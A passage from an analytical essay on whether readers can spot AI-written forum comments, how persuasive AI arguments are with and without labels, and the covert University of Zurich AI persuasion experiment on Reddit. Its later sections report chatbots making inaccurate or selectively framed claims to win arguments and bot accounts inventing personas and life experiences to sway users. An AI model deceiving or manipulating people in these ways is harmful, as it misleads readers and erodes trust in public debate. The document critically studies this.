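where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For P = 0.61, Φ⁻¹ is 0.28. Dividing by √2 gives 0.20, and Φ of that is 58%. The same conversion turns 87.6% into 79%. Forum comments don't arrive with a human twin, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

Feedback has helped in some experiments but not others. In the Czech experiment, participants who saw the answer after each pair averaged 65.1%, about ten points more than those who did not, and their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each new pair. Their confidence was also no longer misleading. But feedback did not help Jakesch's participants, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports accuracy of only about 55% after training in an earlier study. The Czech readers had the advantage of 17 direct comparisons with a single model's writing, while Shulman's training consisted of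 three replies.

Forum readers get almost no feedback on whether they have identified AI-written comments correctly, because posters rarely admit to using AI and a false suspicion feels the same as a correct one. Most are therefore in the same position as the Czech participants who were least accurate when they were most confident.

Forums offer evidence that the experiments left out, such as a poster's earlier comments and answers to questions, and Loth and colleagues acknowledge that their test excluded such social context. This context may not help much, since people in the experiment that supplied Radivojevic's threads could talk to the accounts they were judging and were also right 42% of the time. Detection is also harder in a real thread because nobody has told readers to look for AI. Finally, the experiments used texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, whereas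 a comment that a person drafted and a chatbot reworked has features of both.

### Signs that go out of date

Russell's experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, picking out words such as "crucial" and "testament" that chatbots overused at the time. Sentence patterns, such as listing exactly three things, came next at 35.9%. The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy word, as well as anything in a neutral tone. When the experienced readers wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the journalist had used a word like "delve".

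The best-known sign of AI writing is the em dash, the long dash that some younger internet users call the "ChatGPT hyphen". According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, a Reddit user accused the journalist Bryan Vance of using ChatGPT because of his dashes, although he writes his newsletter about grocery deals himself.

The suspicion has some basis. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, searched 69,632 papers on medRxiv, where medical researchers post papers before journal review. Before ChatGPT's release, 4.2% of the papers' discussion sections contained an em dash. The share was still about 4% in 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. The share hardly changed for acknowledgements, which authors have little reason to polish. Czuma warns that the count cannot identify any particular paper as AI-written. Even if chatbots caused the entire increase, about one in five of the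 2025 papers with a dash would have had one anyway.

Em dash use also varies by model. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted em dashes in essays written by 12 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, its later GPT-5.4 used 1.4, and Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12.

If dashes fall at random, a 150-word comment written at a rate of d dashes per 1,000 words contains at least one with probability

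1 − e^(−0.15 × d)

This gives an 80% chance of a dash for GPT-4.1, 38% for the average human essay and 19% for GPT-5.4. A dash would therefore double the odds that a comment was written by GPT-4.1 rather than one of these essayists, but halve the odds for GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company. Ordinary commenters probably use fewer dashes than published essayists, so a dash may be stronger evidence of AI writing on a forum than these figures suggest. Developers can also change a model's use of dashes deliberately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his team gave ChatGPT more em dashes because users liked them, and that he later thought there were too many.

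Polish may last longer as a sign of AI writing, but careful human writers aim for it too. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), human raters were good at identifying machine-written survey answers, and they found the answers flagged by the study's other checks more polished and detailed. The paper describes human judgment as a reasonable check "if only for the moment", because the respondents had apparently made little effort to hide their use of AI. On a forum, a reader who relies on polish and detail will tend to suspect the people who took the most trouble over their comments.

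Regular contact with new models may help readers recognise AI writing more than any list of signs. Four of Russell's five experienced readers did about as well on o1-pro as on the older models, although none had seen its writing before. They paid more attention to what made an article seem human, such as a journalist's repeated use of the plain word "says". But most of the reading experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy figures may be out of date.

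### How often an accusation would be right

If Ines accused Rob, her chance of being right would depend on the base rate as well as on these percentages. Take the earlier example of a forum where 20 of 1,000 comments, or 2%, are AI-written, and suppose that a reader catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of human comments. The reader flags 16 AI-written comments and 98 human ones, so only 14% of the 114 accusations are right.

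With s for the AI-written share, c for the proportion caught and f for the false positive rate, as in the detector formula,

share of accusations that are right = s × c ÷ (s × c + (1 − s) × f)

On a forum where half the comments are AI-written, the same reader, with the same skill, would flag 400 AI-written comments and 50 human ones, so 89% of the accusations would be right.

At the 2% base rate, this reader judges about 90% of all comments correctly, while someone who assumed every comment was human-written would be right about 98% of them. An accuracy of 90% could still easily feel like skill to the reader.

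The same formula works for the two groups in Russell's study, if their error rates on articles carried over to comments:

| Reader | 2% AI-written | 10% AI-written | 50% AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 14% | 47% | 89% |
| Russell's inexperienced readers | 2% | 11% | 52% |
| Russell's experienced readers | 32% | 72% | 96% |

If 2% of comments were AI-written, the inexperienced readers' accusations would be no more accurate than picking comments at random. Even the experienced readers' accusations would be wrong about two times in three, and they would probably do worse on comments, which are shorter than articles.

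An accusation is more likely to be right than wrong only when s ÷ (1 − s) is greater than f ÷ c, where s is the share of comments that are AI-written, f is the share of human comments the reader wrongly flags, and c is the share of AI-written comments the reader catches. For a reader who catches 80% and wrongly flags 10%, more than 11% of comments must be AI-written. Pangram classified fewer than 2% of Reddit replies and nearly 12% of opening posts as AI-written, so this reader should be much slower to accuse a commenter than to accuse the person who started the thread.

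These figures describe a reader's average accusation, but some comments contain far better evidence than others. One example is the chatbot's opening remark to its user, which Rob cut before posting. If a poster leaves it in, the chance of a false alarm is close to zero, and an accusation would be safe even when few comments are AI-written.

A second reader's opinion helps less when both readers are misled by the same things. If two readers each flagged 80% of AI-written comments and 10% of human ones, and made their mistakes independently, both would flag 64% of AI-written comments and 1% of human ones. If 2% of all comments were AI-written, 57% of the comments both flagged would be AI-written, up from 14% with a single reader. But Jakesch's participants tended to make the same mistakes, and when two people distrust a comment because of its dashes, the second person's judgement adds no new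 evidence.

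## Whether AI-written arguments persuade, and whether a label changes that

Researchers have studied whether AI-written arguments like Rob's comment about high streets change readers' minds, whether that depends on readers not knowing a chatbot wrote them, and whether readers end up better or worse informed, though rarely in the same experiment. Apart from the covert experiment on Reddit, they worked with recruited participants who had agreed to read or chat about a given subject.

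### A single paragraph

The closest match to Rob's comment is a test that Röttger and colleagues ran in June 2026, using paragraphs from their main study of AI writing assistance. They had 7,996 new readers rate their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100, read a paragraph about it and rate their agreement again. Each reader did this five times, with two paragraphs that people had written alone, two AI-assisted ones and one on an irrelevant subject such as lighthouses. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the position each paragraph supported.

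That average might not hold for a random sample of AI-assisted paragraphs, because the team chose the 200 pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer most and the 200 in which it had changed them least. The AI version was 2.87 points more persuasive than the writer's own in the first group, but there was no reliable difference in the second.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the extra persuasion comes from the distortion, not from AI assistance as such. But they didn't assign distortion at random, and in the main study AI helped most when writers came across badly on their own. The high-distortion pairs therefore probably contain more weak human paragraphs, which an AI-assisted version can more easily surpass. The distortion score also averages changes in 20 attributes, so it counts added clarity as well as added extremity. Better writing may have persuaded readers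 as much as exaggerated confidence did.

Either way, one comment would change few votes. If the two hundred people reading Rob's thread held views spread evenly from 0 to 100, a shift of 1.41 points would move about three of them across the midpoint, and a shift of 2.87 points would move about six.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools experiments that compared messages by language models with messages by people. It found a difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Röttger's result of 1.41 points is compatible with this, because it converts to about 0.06 standard deviations. The conversion comes from a British experiment with a similar scale, in which 3.7 points equalled 0.15 standard deviations (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*).

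Röttger's team also measured readers' trust in the writers. For each of four paragraphs, 802 readers each received 20p and could send any part of it to the author. The researchers told them that the author was another participant, who would get three times the amount sent and could return some of it. Readers who sent money therefore depended on the author's fairness to get any back.

Readers sent AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average (2.49p more where distortion was high and 0.58p more where it was low). The stakes were small, and the writers made no real decisions, since the researchers paid every reader one and a half times what they had sent. The game therefore shows that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, but it did not test whether those writers deserved the extra trust.

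### A longer exchange

Rob also answers Ines when she replies, and conversation persuades more than a single message does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) more than a 200-word message by the same model, or about 10 points compared with about 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. On a forum, only Ines has the conversation, and the experiment didn't test how a conversation affects people who only read it.

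In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people argue an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, in a structured ten-minute debate against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, gender, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without them. When GPT-4 didn't have them, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

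Salvi and colleagues first reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal details than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim after a recalculation, so the details may not have made GPT-4 more persuasive. Rob's chatbot knows nothing about Ines beyond her comment, so GPT-4 without the details is the better comparison. However, the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which may have made it less persuasive.

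Length seems to matter a great deal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several newer models with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them, yet AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Their replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When AI was limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since had about eight hours of coaching. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

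A forum removes part of this advantage, because Ines can take a day to reply and write as much as she likes. Matching Rob's output would still take her far more effort than it takes him. If he pastes only a two-sentence retort, he probably loses most of what made AI persuasive in these experiments.

The effects had also faded when the team contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single thread is therefore unlikely to change views in the town for long, though the experiment doesn't show what repeated exposure would do.

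### What readers believe about the source

In debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants recognised GPT-4 about three times in four but did no better than chance at recognising human opponents. Those who thought they were facing AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards. This is not enough to show that hiding AI use is pointless, because the researchers did not control what participants believed. Some people may find it easier to concede to a machine, while others may have suspected a machine because the arguments were good.

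A fairer test gives everyone AI-written text and varies only what they are told about its author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, did this with 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each read a message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label did not significantly change this effect. Among those told nothing about the author, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

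Gallegos and colleagues consider the unlabelled group the right comparison for a labelling law, because human writing would normally have no label. But that comparison may understate how much Rob gains by concealing AI authorship, since nearly a third of the unlabelled readers guessed that the author was AI. Rob's readers see a neighbour's name, so the group told that a human policy expert wrote the text is a better match, although an expert is a more impressive author than Rob.

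The human label added 1.04 points compared with the AI label, with a margin of error from −0.80 to +2.89. Concealment may therefore have added nothing, but it could also have added as much as AI assistance did in Röttger's high-distortion pairs. Among older readers, however, the AI label did reduce persuasion compared with the human label. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm opinions, so that the messages could shift readers' views.

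Experiments on conspiracy theories have given conflicting answers. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and introducing the chatbot as an "expert" rather than as AI made no significant difference. But only 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected AI. Excluding those who suspected AI did not change the result.

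In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine each debate a pandemic conspiracy theory with Claude. Some knew they were talking to AI. Others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to maintain the deception. Claude followed the same instructions for both groups. Belief in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to AI and by 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a human.

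The team had expected the reverse, because earlier research suggested that people consider machines impartial. Instead, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, and those who saw their partner as neutral tended to change their minds more.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in that group. If those 87 had changed their minds only as much as people in the AI group did, including them would have cut the gap from about 6 points to 4. In both groups, the chatbot also deliberately wrote in a more human, less polite style, which may have seemed odd to people who knew it was AI.

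Even so, this is the best evidence that hiding a chatbot can make it more persuasive. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source matters more when the subject affects people personally, and that attitudes to AI may have worsened since the earlier experiments. The closure affects Ines's livelihood, so she might react to a label more like their participants than like Americans reading about student athletes.

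### Labels that say more than "AI"

We learn little about concealment from label experiments if the participants already know they are talking to AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with a campaign's bot that argued for a policy. The bot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one, but 98% to 99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had been talking to AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) also found that a basic AI disclosure made no significant difference, in an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to flatter them.

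Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the bot's instructions as well, including the side it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its aim. This cut the effect to 6.3 points. It is unclear which part of the disclosure caused the drop, because participants saw all of it together.

Similarly, if Rob wrote that he had asked a chatbot to show that Ines is wrong, readers would learn more than they would from the label "AI-generated". They could infer that the chatbot might have defended Ines if she had asked. But they already know that Rob wants to win, so the disclosure might affect them less than it affected people who had not seen the bot's instructions.

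Distrust of a particular chatbot also makes its arguments less persuasive. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken view about economics, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. All of them knew they would be talking to ChatGPT. Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken view by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants given the strongest warning were told that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and were shown OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller reduction.

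Most of the effect survived the warning, and people who saw it wrote more and argued back more. This suggests that readers might examine Rob's comment more critically if they thought its real author was against them. By hiding the chatbot, Rob avoids any distrust of AI, but he doesn't look neutral, because everyone knows he supports the closure. A chatbot speaking openly for itself could conceivably seem fairer to Ines than Rob does.

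Readers do not always believe labels that say whether a person or an AI wrote a comment. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge flawed arguments, some participants suspected that AI had written polished comments labelled as human. Others decided that a person must have written an AI-labelled comment because it contained typos or emotional language.

### A bot that declared itself

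Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built a chatbot that suggested arguments a group had missed, without pretending to be anyone. They surveyed 66 experts to compile a list of arguments about using AI in healthcare, then had groups of four or five people discuss the subject online for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it.

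In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 people, groups without the bot mentioned an average of 15.4 different arguments. Groups mentioned 16.6 when the bot appeared as "Alex (AI Moderator)" and 17.4 when it appeared as "Alex (Moderator)". Individual participants used significantly more arguments with either moderator than without the bot, but the difference between the two moderators could be due to chance. The bot had no significant effect in this experiment when it posed as an ordinary participant or appeared as an AI participant.

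Some of the gain may come from participants repeating the bot, since an argument it suggested counted as mentioned if a participant took it up. The bot offered up to three arguments per discussion, and groups with the AI moderator mentioned about one more argument than groups without a bot. Vuk and colleagues also found that the bot did not make participation more balanced. Participants tended to rate discussions with the AI moderator as less representative of everyone's views, despite the additional arguments.

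The experiment still shows that people will use arguments from a bot identified as AI. Someone who wants the town to hear a neglected point about deliveries doesn't need to hide where it came from. The finding may not apply to Rob, though, because he wants to win and the bot in the experiment did not argue for a side.

### Whether readers end up better informed

Most persuasion experiments can't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate, because they use questions with no agreed answer, such as whether colleges should pay athletes. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz instead. Quiz takers chose between two answers to each of ten questions while chatting with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They knew the persuader could be either and might not be helpful. For each question,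 the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

| Persuader | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude therefore added 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and took away 15.1 when it argued against it. If it argues for the right answer on a share q of the questions, quiz takers gain on average only if

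12.2 × q > 15.1 × (1 − q)

which means q must be above 55%. For human persuaders, who added or took away 7.8 points, the threshold is 50%.

Suppose a factual dispute has one right answer and equal numbers of posters argue for each side. If Claude wrote all the comments and each reader saw only one, readers would be right about 1.5 percentage points less often than if they had read nothing. With human persuaders, the gains from arguments for the right answer and the losses from arguments against it would cancel out. Readers of a real thread see both sides, which may protect them, but the quiz did not test this.

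Chatbots asked to win an argument don't always stick to the truth. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% as accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, but it made the claims less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

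In the settings estimated to be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is a difference between six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation and about one. The inaccuracies themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended instead on the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims may get more wrong.

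In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some newer models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Participants mostly couldn't tell, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to their sense that their partner had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive. If Rob's chatbot invented the recovery in shopper numbers, his readers would probably find it as convincing as a real one.

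Checking each claim would not solve the whole problem. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a model told to use only accurate information could still strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, although less than it did without that instruction. It did so by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Rob's chatbot could likewise cite two towns where trade recovered and omit five where it did not.

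The same abilities can correct mistakes. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT moved people towards the consensus among economists. But the researchers chose which side it argued for, whereas on the forum Rob makes that choice, and he made it before seeing any evidence.

Concealment may harm accuracy most clearly by making it harder for readers to learn from a chatbot's mistakes. In the quiz, Liu and colleagues looked at participants who had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, these participants followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They could adjust their trust in Claude because they kept the same partner throughout. If Ines catches a false claim in Rob's comment, she can trust Rob less, but she has no reason to doubt the next poster who pastes from the same chatbot.

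## The covert experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments from dozens of accounts, mostly on the Reddit forum r/changemyview (CMV), without telling the users, the volunteer moderators or Reddit. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The experiment comes closer than any laboratory study with recruited participants to showing what hidden AI arguments do in a real debate, but its results exist only in a short, unpublished draft.

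### How the accounts chose what to post

That unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a largely automated process. Software first dropped any post that required knowledge of events after 2023. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and readability. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model judged them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harm, and an account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

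A comment succeeded if it won a delta, the forum's mark of a changed view.

| Condition | What the models worked from | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post's title and text | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | A version of GPT-4o trained further on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
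| Human comments | – | 2.7% | 2–3% |

For the personalised condition, another model guessed the poster's characteristics from their last 100 posts and comments. This seems to have made very little difference. Judging by the confidence intervals, each AI condition had about 160 posts, so the personalised comments would have won about 29 deltas and the generic ones about 27. Salvi's debate experiment, after its correction, also found no clear benefit from giving GPT-4 personal details. Rob's chatbot has only what Ines wrote, so the generic condition is closest to his case.

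The community-aligned comments were the least persuasive, although their model was trained on comments that had persuaded people. Perhaps the training taught it the forum's tone but weakened whatever made the other comments persuasive. But this condition used only GPT-4o, while the other two also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so the training may not explain the difference.

### Three to six times as persuasive

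The draft describes the AI comments as three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The team randomised posts among the three AI conditions, but the human comments came from whoever chose to reply, so this comparison depends on how the team counted the human comments.

It counted only direct replies to the opening post, which under the forum's rules must challenge the poster's view. A human reply succeeded if a delta appeared anywhere in the exchange that followed. Both choices favour the humans. *I understand your perspective* (2026) counted every comment on the forum's social and political posts and found that 7,254 of 864,890, or 0.84%, earned a delta. Compared with that rate, the generic comments would look 20 times as persuasive.

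Even the 2.7% figure mixes careful replies with hurried ones, so the draft also compares the AI comments with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised comments won deltas at a higher rate than 99% of these users and 98% of the experts among them, who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. This is better evidence than the overall average, but few people generate 16 replies and post the best one, as the experiment did. Rob posts the first answer he gets, which would probably do less well.

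Replying quickly may also have helped the AI comments. If early replies tripled the human rate, in line with the advantage Tan and colleagues found, that rate would rise to 8.1%, close to the community-aligned result but less than half of either of the other two. The draft reports that the results held after an adjustment for timing but gives no figures.

Deleted posts are a bigger problem. The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts by the time of the draft, but the team discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478. Opening posters who ignore their challengers break the forum's rules, so the remaining posts probably came from people who were more open to persuasion. The comparison is fair in this respect if the figure for humans also leaves out deleted posts, but the draft does not say whether it does.

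If it doesn't, the AI comments should be judged on all 1,061 posts. They won about 70 deltas on the 478 that survived. If they won none on the others, their success rate would be 6.6%, about two and a half times the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a similar rate of 7.7%. The AI comments still did better than the human ones, but by much less than the draft's headline suggests.

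Alpert and Adams (2025) raise another objection in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, that the accounts may have been persuading other language models. This could have happened in some threads. But the detector in La Cava's study never flagged more than 3.45% of the forum's opening posts in a quarter, so other bots could explain the result only if the detector missed a great many bot-written posts.

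A delta doesn't always mean that someone changed sides, either. In one discussion the draft uses as an illustration, a poster wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. The poster gave one delta to a reply about resentment between colleagues, for raising factors they had ignored, and another for the suggestion that all teachers should earn more. Neither delta shows that the poster had abandoned the original view.

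CMV's posters have also asked for counterarguments, and people who haven't may be much harder to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot shifted its users' attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations.

### Who noticed

The draft states that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, and suggests that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Logan MacGregor, who later became a CMV moderator, says in Community Signal's *University of Zurich researchers conducted an AI persuasion experiment* that he had identified one of the accounts as a bot. He suspected it was part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign, and came to regret not reporting the account.

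Others may also have kept their suspicions to themselves, since the forum's rules discourage people from voicing them in a thread. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to reassure users that Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many readers were fooled, although it is consistent with the experiments in which ordinary readers recognised AI text little better than chance.

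Reddit was better than its users at detecting the accounts. It removed 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers disclosed, according to Alpert and Adams. A company spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Its filters may have reacted to the accounts' behaviour, so this is not evidence that the comments read as machine-written. It does show that an account can blend into a thread and still be caught by the platform's checks.

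The filters also complicate the results. MacGregor recalled that Reddit had shadow-banned a good number of the accounts, which hid their comments from other users. Nobody could have suspected those comments or given them a delta. If the draft's figures include any of them, its success rates are too low.

### Argument or invented experience

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. The archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, with a median length of 226 words. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label these comments.

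By their count, 67.2% of comments targeted or adopted an identity. Comments that targeted an identity (46.1%) referred to characteristics of the other person, such as their age or religion. In those that adopted one (42.9%), the account claimed to be a certain kind of person. Nearly all the comments also made some claim to authority. Of all comments, 74.8% referred to outside sources such as laws or research, 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience, and only 3.9% claimed formal training or expertise.

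The targeting figure is probably too high. Jaidka and Ahmed's examples include a comment labelled for the word "Teenagers" in a discussion of why teenagers seek mental health diagnoses, and another labelled for "American tourists". Both terms refer to groups under discussion, which may not include the person the account was answering.

The figure for first-hand experience matters more, because a language model has none and must have invented every such claim. If the labels are right, nearly two comments in three contained false testimony. Jaidka and Ahmed read 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors, but for the authority labels they relied on a scheme tested in other research. They also did not check whether the outside sources existed or supported the claims, so some of that evidence could be false too.

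Jaidka and Ahmed contrast these figures with earlier studies of CMV, in which most human counterarguments made no claim to authority. Those studies used other threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that a comparison with human comments in the same threads is still needed. Differences in topic or labelling may explain part of the contrast.

One account described an invented Hispanic wife whose father had received an amnesty in 1993 and whose relatives, except for two aunts, favoured strict immigration control. The Decoder reports that another claimed to have been a surrogate mother when arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. The team had set aside the models' usual safeguards. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the team's instructions forbade lying about facts and real events but let the models make up a persona with past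 experiences.

That distinction is weak in a debate, because someone who reads about the strict immigrant family learns, or thinks they learn, something about how immigrants vote and why. Like the veterans' accounts in the discussion of TsviBT's essay, the story is worthless as evidence unless somebody lived it. Readers can't check it, and many would consider it rude to try.

Willison, a software developer, also argued that the experiment might show only that debaters who invent details about their lives do better than those who stick to the truth, rather than how AI compares with people. Some human commenters on Reddit surely invent stories too, but it is hard to believe that they do so in two comments out of three.

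The archive cannot settle how many deltas the false testimony won. It doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to, and Jaidka and Ahmed studied the wording of the comments, not their success. A rough calculation shows how powerful the inventions would have to be to explain everything. Suppose that the 35.3% of comments without a claimed experience won deltas at the human rate of 2.7%. If the three conditions were the same size, their average was 14.6%, so the other comments would have needed a rate of

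(14.6 − 0.353 × 2.7) ÷ 0.647 = 21%

That is nearly eight times the human rate, and invented anecdotes alone seem unlikely to explain it. Chatbots have also persuaded people in controlled experiments without claiming personal experience. The arguments themselves probably account for some of the difference, but we can only guess how much. A fourth condition that barred invented experiences would have shown this.

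Rob's comment about the high street doesn't include an invented personal history, so the experiment's results may overstate how persuasive he could be. They would apply more closely to him if he had asked the chatbot to write as a shopkeeper whose own street had closed to cars.

### The ethics dispute

The experiment grew out of a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The university's ethics committee for arts and social sciences received the application in April 2024. Research Live reports that the application covered four studies, including one that would use chatbots in online forums. The committee considered that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that such advice is not legally binding (*Reddit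 Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

The researchers broke CMV's ban on undisclosed AI content and told users nothing while the experiment was running. The moderators said in a public statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), that the committee had authorised arguments based on values. The team switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting the committee again.

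On 17 March 2025, the moderators found a message from the researchers disclosing the experiment. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They wrote that users of the forum ask for arguments against their views, and that telling them about the AI would have made the experiment unfeasible. They also said they had checked every comment for harm.

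The checks are the weakest part of this defence. One account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, according to The Decoder, and the survivor and counsellor personas appeared in conversations about abuse. The point about feasibility is better, because the experiment aimed to find out what happens when people don't know that a comment came from a machine, and a user who knew might well have responded differently.

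That argument doesn't excuse not telling the moderators. Interviewed about the case in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst accepts that researchers may sometimes go without participants' consent, but only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify this. She says researchers must afterwards explain themselves to participants and let them withdraw their data. She adds that research in a community also needs the consent of whoever has authority over it.

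The CMV moderators would have refused permission for the experiment. They said researchers could study persuasion without experimenting on people who had not agreed to it, and pointed to OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. OpenAI's approach avoids the deception, but it relies on recruited testers and cannot show how the original poster would have reacted. The realism of the Zurich team's experiment had some value, but the deception is harder to justify when the design leaves it unclear what persuaded people.

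The moderators also worried about the forum as a whole. MacGregor feared that publication in a prominent journal would turn CMV into a sandbox for other researchers, and thought that ethics committees pay too little attention to harm done to communities. One moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that the moderators gladly help researchers who approach them first and don't manipulate users.

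The moderators complained to the university and asked for, among other things, a public apology and steps to prevent publication. The ethics committee replied that it had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. It promised stricter scrutiny and coordination with communities. But it had no power to prevent publication, and the university judged that suppressing the study would be disproportionate because its insights were important and its risks minimal. On 26 April, the moderators told the forum about the experiment.

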